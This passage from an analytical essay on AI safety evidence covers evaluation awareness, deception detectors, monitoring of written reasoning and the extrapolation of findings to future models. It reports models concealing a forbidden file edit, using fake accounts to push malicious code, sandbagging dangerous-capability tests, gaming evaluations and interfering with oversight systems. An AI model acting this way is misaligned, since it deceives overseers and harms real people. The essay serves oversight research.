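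Chess also makes the task unusually easy. AlphaZero's search leaves a record of the alternatives it rejected, which a language model normally does not. People can also use a strong chess program to test whether an unfamiliar idea is good. The nearest equivalent for language models is probably formal mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. In most work done with language models, an overseer who did not understand a concept could not independently check whether it was sound. The pupils were also experts with centuries of theory behind them, and a system far ahead of every expert in its field might have no suitable pupils.

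In one respect, though, AlphaZero should be harder to understand than a language model, because it learned without human examples, while language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. McGrath and colleagues argue that if human concepts appear even in AlphaZero, they are likely to appear in other capable systems. That argument is persuasive for current language models, but it becomes weaker as developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, which is closer to how AlphaZero learned.

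One strong language model appears to use concepts familiar to humans, at least when it misbehaves. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes what Anthropic found in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from public release in 2026. In one case, the model gave itself permission to edit a file it should not have touched, then removed the evidence and called this innocent tidying. Internal features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that translates activations into English described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

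This kind of translation may also help with unfamiliar concepts, but the tool's output is limited to words. If a model used a concept with no English name, the tool would presumably produce the nearest phrase, and a reader might not realise that anything was missing. Researchers could check a translation the way Schut and colleagues checked their lessons, by seeing whether someone who had read it could predict what the model would do in new cases.

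### How often models suspect a test

People understand the concept of being tested, so evaluation awareness causes a different problem from unfamiliar concepts. Researchers test a probe or an audit on cases they have set up, then rely on it in real use. If the model can tell the test cases from real use, its behavior and activations may differ between them.

Larger models' activations seem to distinguish tests from real use more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to make this distinction in models of different sizes from the Phi-3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS families. The probes' AUROC, a measure of how well they separated the two, increased with model size according to a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied it by roughly the same factor. Size mattered more than model family. AUROC cannot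 exceed 1, so this trend must eventually flatten.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studied 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families and found that the depth at which they represent whether they are being tested also shifts with size. A probe used at the same layer in a larger model might therefore miss the signal, just as the refusal direction failed in the largest Qwen model until researchers moved it deeper.

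Both studies measured whether a model's activations contain information that distinguishes tests from real use. A model might contain this information without drawing any conclusion from it. The 2026 study built its probes from 203 synthetic prompt pairs, so the signal might partly reflect differences in writing style.

Results from the largest models are more relevant to overseers. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

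The 96% figure shows how well the model recognises tests only when compared with how often it suspects a test in real use. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real conversations, it would be unable to tell the two apart, and any good behaviour that depended on the suspicion would carry over to real use. If it suspected a test in only 5% of real conversations, its behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The figure also counts every run in which the model considered the possibility of a test, and in those runs it may often have decided that the situation was real.

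Models can also mistake real use for a test. The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's own testing was Claude Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that it was in a test therefore did not reliably explain why it attacked.

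### What awareness does to a test result

Suppose a model would misbehave in 20% of the real situations that an audit is meant to represent, but never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test. If it sees through 96 out of 100 test runs, only the other four can reveal anything. The chance that it behaves well in all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

so an audit with 100 clean runs would be fairly likely even though the model was dangerous. If the model had seen through none of them, the chance of 100 clean runs would be about 2 in 10 billion.

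This is a worst case, since a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. To tell how far a real model is from that case, researchers need to know how much awareness changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that developers have not reported this. At Anthropic, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

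Without such an estimate, apparent progress is hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers trained reasoning models to think about written safety rules before acting, and the models schemed much less. But the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* notes that the improvement partly reflected greater awareness of being tested. A year later, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether better training or awareness of the test explained why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests based on the incident.

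Awareness of being tested can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. Evaluators could then mistake a deliberately low score for a real inability. The findings of inability discussed earlier, such as poor control over written reasoning, assume that the models tried.

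### Labels that nobody can supply

Even if a model never suspected it was being tested, researchers would struggle to check how well a deception detector works. To measure its accuracy, they need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field currently lacks such examples and that several obstacles make them hard to collect.

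Deception is hard to label because a false statement is deceptive only if the model believes it to be false and means to mislead. With a simple lie, researchers can be fairly sure of both. For example, they might confirm that a model correctly places Paris in France, then instruct it to claim that Paris is in Germany. But suppose a model writes a long report on an experiment and leaves out a flaw in the data. It might have missed the flaw, thought it unimportant, or hidden it. The text is the same in all three cases, and researchers can't rely on a probe to distinguish them because they are still trying to establish how accurate the probe is. Even Claude Opus 4.6's misreported sum was hard to label, though the facts were simple and researchers had several white-box tools.

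A detector's overall success rate depends on the cases without labels as well as on those with them. If a share $u$ of a model's deceptions are subtle, the probe catches a share

$$s = (1-u)\,s_{\text{simple}} + u\,s_{\text{subtle}}$$

of the total. Take a probe that catches 95% of simple lies, and suppose that 30% of deceptions are subtle. Its overall rate could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%, depending on $s_{\text{subtle}}$. More simple lies in the test set would pin down $s_{\text{simple}}$ more precisely but would not narrow that range at all.

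Greater capability is likely to make the problem worse. A more capable model can do work that people cannot check, so they may not know whether its statements are true, let alone whether it believes them. It may also rarely deceive when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers would then have to tell it to lie to get examples of deception, and a probe trained on those examples might detect obedience to an instruction, or an artificial situation, instead of deception.

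One way around the lack of labels is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether auditors can find it. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thinks auditors can usually find such goals at present if the model is introspectively aware of them. They can use white-box methods or a prefill attack, in which they write the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. But he suspects today's researchers may be working in "easy-mode". Szablewski and colleagues' results support his caution, since the same tool found a planted habit far less often when a model had acquired it in a more realistic way. Smith and colleagues judge several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

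### Reading the suspicion and removing its causes

The most promising response to evaluation awareness is to look for the awareness itself. Labels are easier to get for this than for deception, because researchers know which prompts they wrote as tests. They could sort runs by how strongly the activations indicate that the model suspects a test, then compare its behaviour at each level of suspicion. It would be somewhat reassuring if the behaviour were the same at every level, though runs with little suspicion may be scarce in the strongest models.

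The labels are slightly wrong for this purpose, however, because they record whether a prompt is a test, while behaviour depends on whether the model believes it is one. Mythos 5 apparently took real people for simulated ones, so a detector trained on the true status of each prompt could be wrong about the model's belief in the cases that matter.

Detecting test awareness from a model's activations will become more important if models write less of their reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy brief, notes that much of what is known about deliberate underperformance comes from models' written reasoning. OpenAI also uses written reasoning to measure "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored instead of only about the task. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. A drop in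 written mentions of testing could therefore mean that a model suspects it is being tested less often, or only that it is writing less.

Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. But the company accepts that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. A more capable model will probably need fewer clues to recognise a test. Some scenarios, such as a chance to seize control of a company's servers, will also be hard to make convincing without making them dangerous.

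Another approach is to accept that models will recognise tests and train them to behave the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic already asks for this in its written principles for Claude. Tests alone cannot confirm that a model has learned it, so developers would have to compare test results with data from monitoring real use.

A model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, but bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even if the model says it thought nobody real would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse while attacking real people.

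## How far to discount present evidence

A finding about today's models may stop holding because of a new architecture, training method or skill, and nobody knows which of these the next systems will have. People who rely on such findings still have to decide how much weight to give them. Researchers in other sciences face the same problem when they study one population to learn about another, and philosophers have explained much of what makes it hard.

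### Rats, mice and people

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, calls this the problem of extrapolation in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers know that a cause has an effect in one population and want to know whether it has the same effect in another, which probably differs in relevant ways. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments did not find that they cause it in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Experimenting on people would be unethical, so scientists had to decide whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or more like mice.

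One simple rule is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it should not. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this rule lets researchers extrapolate most freely when they know least about the target, because they are then aware of fewer differences. People follow the same rule when they expect a probe to work on next year's model because nobody has shown that it won't.

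A better approach would be to show that the same mechanism operates in both populations, but this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To establish that rats are a good stand-in for people, scientists would need to know how aflatoxins act in people, and if they knew that, they would not need to study rats.

Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps from cause to effect in the population they can study, then compare the two populations only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Late steps are especially useful because the effects of earlier differences should show up there. The first phase of aflatoxin metabolism was similar in rats, mice and people, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type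 of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were a better model for people than mice were, without tracing the whole process in a living person.

### Doing the same for an AI system

In the earlier example, a monitor catches difficult sabotage by reading a model's chain of thought. That finding depends on several steps, from how much the model can do without writing to whether the monitor understands what the model writes. Developers can compare a new model with its predecessor at each step without waiting for real sabotage. The most informative test is to plant an influence on the model's answer and see whether the reasoning reveals it, because a problem at any earlier step should show up in that test.

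Process tracing works much better for a model that already exists than for one that does not. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes explaining an effect already observed in the target from predicting one not yet observed there. The aflatoxin case involved explanation, since people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Khosrowi argues that process tracing is unlikely to help much with predictions, at least when researchers rely on the quantitative data that economists prefer. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can examine most of the steps directly, but a funder choosing which interpretability research will be useful in three years can't, because the models it would apply to don't exist yet.

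Khosrowi also separates three ways in which populations can differ. A relevant quantity may have a different value, the strength of its influence may differ, or the causal structure itself may be different. Suppose the effect of some change is

$$b + gW$$

where $b$ is its basic effect, $W$ is another quantity that alters the effect, and $g$ is the strength of that influence. Khosrowi's example is smaller school classes, which may help more when teachers are better. Researchers who know $b$ and $g$ from one school system can measure teacher quality $W$ in another and adjust their prediction.

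The conflicting results on RL and control over written reasoning could have this form, with RL changing control by $b + gW$ points, where $W$ is the strength of the base model. If, for illustration, $b = -3$ and $g = 0.5$, RL would lower control by 2 points in a model with $W = 2$ and raise it by 2 points in one with $W = 10$. If this were the explanation, researchers could have predicted the reversal in GPT-6 Astra by adjusting for base-model strength. But if OpenAI's training data also changed $g$, the adjustment would give the wrong answer, and researchers could learn the new $g$ only by training the model and measuring the effect. A new architecture could also change the structure of the relationship, and the formula might then not apply at all.

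Using a finding can also make it false. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners, who now had to harvest quickly, began renting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours, and the ties between rich and poor villagers broke down. Similarly, the finding that a monitor catches cheating may be true only as long as developers do not penalise what it catches. An estimate of how long a finding will stay true should therefore specify how people will use it.

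Even when extrapolation succeeds, it may establish less than the original experiment did. As Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's main theorem lets researchers conclude that a cause has a positive effect in the target, but not how large the effect is. Likewise, the claim that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor is more likely to remain true of more capable AI systems than the claim that a particular monitor catches 90% of bad cases.

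### Spreading the bet

Before a future system exists, people can consider the kinds of system it might be and estimate how well a finding would hold for each. If $H$ means that the finding still holds, then

$$P(H) = \sum_k P(k)\,P(H \mid k)$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that the system will be of kind $k$, and $P(H \mid k)$ is the chance that the finding holds if it is.

Take the claim that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches at least 80% of attempts at difficult sabotage. The claim needs a threshold, because otherwise nobody could decide later whether it had held. Suppose that the next generation could consist of scaled-up versions of present models, models that owe much more of their ability to RL, or models that do most of their long reasoning in activations. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 for these kinds, and chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that the finding holds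 for each, the result is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.69$$

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Someone who expects latent reasoning to spread might use 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead, which gives 0.50. The two forecasters agree about how each kind of system would behave and differ only about what developers will build, so more interpretability experiments would not settle their disagreement.

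The same calculation gives quite different answers for other findings. In the table, the last two columns use the two sets of probabilities above.

| Finding | Scaled-up | RL-heavy | Latent reasoning | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor of written reasoning catches most difficult sabotage | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Retrained probes detect simple concepts | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
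| Circuit tracing gives insight on about a quarter of prompts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The finding about probes barely depends on the forecast, because some evidence suggests that simple concepts remain detectable across designs. The exact figure for circuit tracing will probably change with any kind of system, and it could rise or fall.

The kinds must not overlap, but Astra combined heavy RL with recurrent depth. A forecaster can add a fourth kind for such combinations. It is also sensible to assign some probability to systems that nobody has thought of. If the first forecaster gives these systems a probability of 0.1 and reduces the others in proportion, the answer for written reasoning lies between 0.62, if the finding always fails for these systems, and 0.72, if it always holds.

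Most of the probabilities in the table have little data behind them, so the formula is useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter. OpenAI found that larger models that reason briefly are harder to monitor than smaller models that reason at length, so 0.9 for scaled-up models may be too high. AISI's likelihood ratings could inform some of the numbers. Records of past retests would be better, but few exist, and researchers often repeat an experiment because they expect an interesting result. Trott also notes that nobody has a clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

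It also helps with the problem of safeguards that fail together. Suppose a developer has two safeguards, each with the chances in the first row of the table, and that within any one kind of system they fail independently. With the first forecaster's probabilities, the chance that both fail is

$$0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.35 \times 0.4^2 + 0.15 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.16$$

Multiplying the overall failure rates would give $0.31^2 \approx 0.10$. The true figure is higher because a change to latent reasoning would threaten both safeguards at once.

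How long a finding lasts also depends on the pace of development. If a finding has an independent 90% chance of surviving each release, it has a 73% chance of surviving three releases and a 53% chance of surviving six. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, judged development there to be very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right, a result could lose its value about twice as fast as before. It therefore makes more sense to tie a finding's expiry date to releases or measured capability than to a number of months.

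### Could anyone have forecast Astra's score?

Three successive OpenAI models scored 1.7%, 16.1% and 60.9% for control over written reasoning. These scores can serve as a small test of forecasting rules. Suppose a forecaster had seen the first two and had to predict the third.

| Rule | Prediction | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 16% | −45 |
| Straight line | 31% | −30 |
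| Straight line in log-odds | 68% | +7 |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A score of $p$ corresponds to log-odds of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first two scores have log-odds of −4.06 and −1.65, an increase of 2.41. Adding the same increase again gives 0.76, which converts to a score of 68%. The rule therefore multiplies the odds by about 11 at each release, but the odds rose about eightfold between the second and third models.

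Log-odds suit percentages because a straight line on this scale can never go below 0% or above 100%. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that moves slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. In log-odds, the larger of the two increases had already happened by GPT-5.6 Sol, when the score was only 16.1%. A forecaster looking at percentage points would have thought the larger increase was still to come.

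But it is easy to choose the right scale once the answer is known, and other scales would have given worse forecasts. If the score had risen by the same factor each time, the third would have been an impossible 152%. If the rate of slips per sentence had kept falling by the same factor, again assuming 50 sentences per chain, the third score would have been 44%, which is 17 points too low. The first two scores do not show that log-odds are a better scale than slip rates.

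This series is also not a fair sample of safety measurements, because it attracted attention by rising so much. "No change" might easily be the best forecast for measures that nobody wrote about. It would also have seemed natural in March 2026, before the first rise. So people could have used the log-odds rule to anticipate Astra's result only after Sol.

A proper test requires choosing the prediction rule before seeing the result. For the next score in the series, the no-change rule predicts 61%, a straight line in log-odds through the last two points predicts 93%, and a straight line in percentages predicts 106%. The series so far modestly supports the view that when a weakness that protects overseers starts to disappear, even a small rise in scores from near zero is a reason to expect a much larger one soon.

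### Good news, bad news and the cost of being wrong

Wrongly trusting a safeguard could do much more harm than wrongly distrusting it. Trott says that whether a mistaken extrapolation is acceptable depends on its harms and benefits. The greater potential harm is a reason to require more certainty before acting on reassuring findings, but it doesn't make those findings less likely to be true, so it doesn't justify discounting them more than alarming ones.

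Suppose a precaution costs $c$, and that dropping it would cause a loss of $L$ if the reassuring finding fails. If the finding has a probability $p$ of holding, dropping the precaution is worthwhile only if

$$(1-p)L < c$$

If the loss is 100 times the cost of the precaution, $p$ must exceed 0.99 to justify dropping the precaution, so 0.69 is far too low. If the finding is instead alarming, such as a demonstration that a model can escape a weak sandbox, and the precaution would prevent the loss, then the precaution is worthwhile when the chance that the danger persists is above 0.01, so 0.69 is ample. The same probability therefore justifies keeping the precaution in both cases. Anyone who also lowers the estimate for reassuring findings because errors could cause a large loss is counting that loss twice.

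There are, however, good reasons to think that reassuring findings are less durable. Many of them rest on something a model can't do, and developers are trying to make models do more. They are also harder to establish. If a model misbehaved in 3% of cases, a test of 100 runs would miss this about 5% of the time. A September 2026 addition to OpenAI's system card for Astra makes a similar point, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

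The models may also bias the results. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing that AI models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate or oversee them. A model that succeeded would probably make its results look too good. Anthropic also uses its models for a growing share of its safety research, so the error could spread beyond a single test.

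Alarming findings have weaknesses too. Many results on evading monitors show only what a model does when told to evade them. People also try to fix the problems they find, as Anwar and colleagues did with damaged reasoning.

Discouraging findings about tools may deserve at least as large a discount as reassuring ones. If researchers gave up on single neurons too soon after 2023, as Cammarata's later results suggest, they neglected that research for up to three years. A developer who concluded from Astra that written reasoning could not be saved might make a similar mistake and adopt a design that removes it.

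### Why a low-risk verdict expires

Companies already publish judgements that depend on this kind of extrapolation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, partly on the basis of experience with earlier models. It lists as one limitation of its case that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" about six months later.

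In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

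A verdict based on limited capability is especially likely to expire. The risk from deliberate sabotage can be written as

$$P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model makes a serious attempt during its use, and that such an attempt succeeds once in a thousand times. The risk is 1 in 10,000. If its successor has the same motives but succeeds one time in ten, the risk is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times higher with no change in alignment. If researchers had instead judged the first model's risk to be low because they had strong evidence that it would not try, that evidence would be more relevant to the successor, provided that the training was similar.

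Models rated low-risk can still be close to a warning threshold. In its later, more thorough *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that conclusion on 5 November, almost four months after the date it applied to.

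Assessors can reduce the danger of misuse by stating the limits of their conclusions. In 2025, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company extended that rating to future models only within a specified scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* limits its pilot assessment of AI agents at four developers to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so a reader in December can see that it did not cover Astra.

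### Measuring again at each release

Developers need to repeat these measurements whenever they produce a substantially different model, ideally before they release it. OpenAI's promise to keep reporting its models' control over their written reasoning and Anthropic's periodic risk reports are steps in this direction. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a plan to publish a risk report every three to six months, though Anthropic can change the policy at any time. That schedule is useful for an overall review but may be too slow to keep a single finding current, because a new model can appear soon after a report.

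Changes to tests make it hard to measure the same thing twice. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should not generally compare scores from different system cards. It dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September, however, it also reported Astra's results on the new versions. Such overlap makes a long series of measurements possible, because researchers who run both the old and new tests on at least one model can tell how much of a later change in scores comes from the test.

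The same score on the same test can mean different things for different models. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. thezvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores only stay level while tests become more misleading. That may be too pessimistic, but it is another reason for developers to report how much evaluation awareness affects each score.

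Developers also need to decide in advance what result would change their plans. OpenAI's system card says that Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for internal use. By contrast, the card's safety overview calls preserving monitorability a core goal and says OpenAI takes the downward trend seriously, but gives no limit on how far monitorability may fall before the company has to act. Without a limit, each release can be slightly worse than the last and still seem acceptable.

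A limit would not have to block a release. After seeing Sol's score of 16.1%, OpenAI could have announced that above 30% it would require a second source of evidence, besides a clean chain of thought, that an agent had behaved well. The number would have been debatable, but Astra's 60.9% would clearly have exceeded it.
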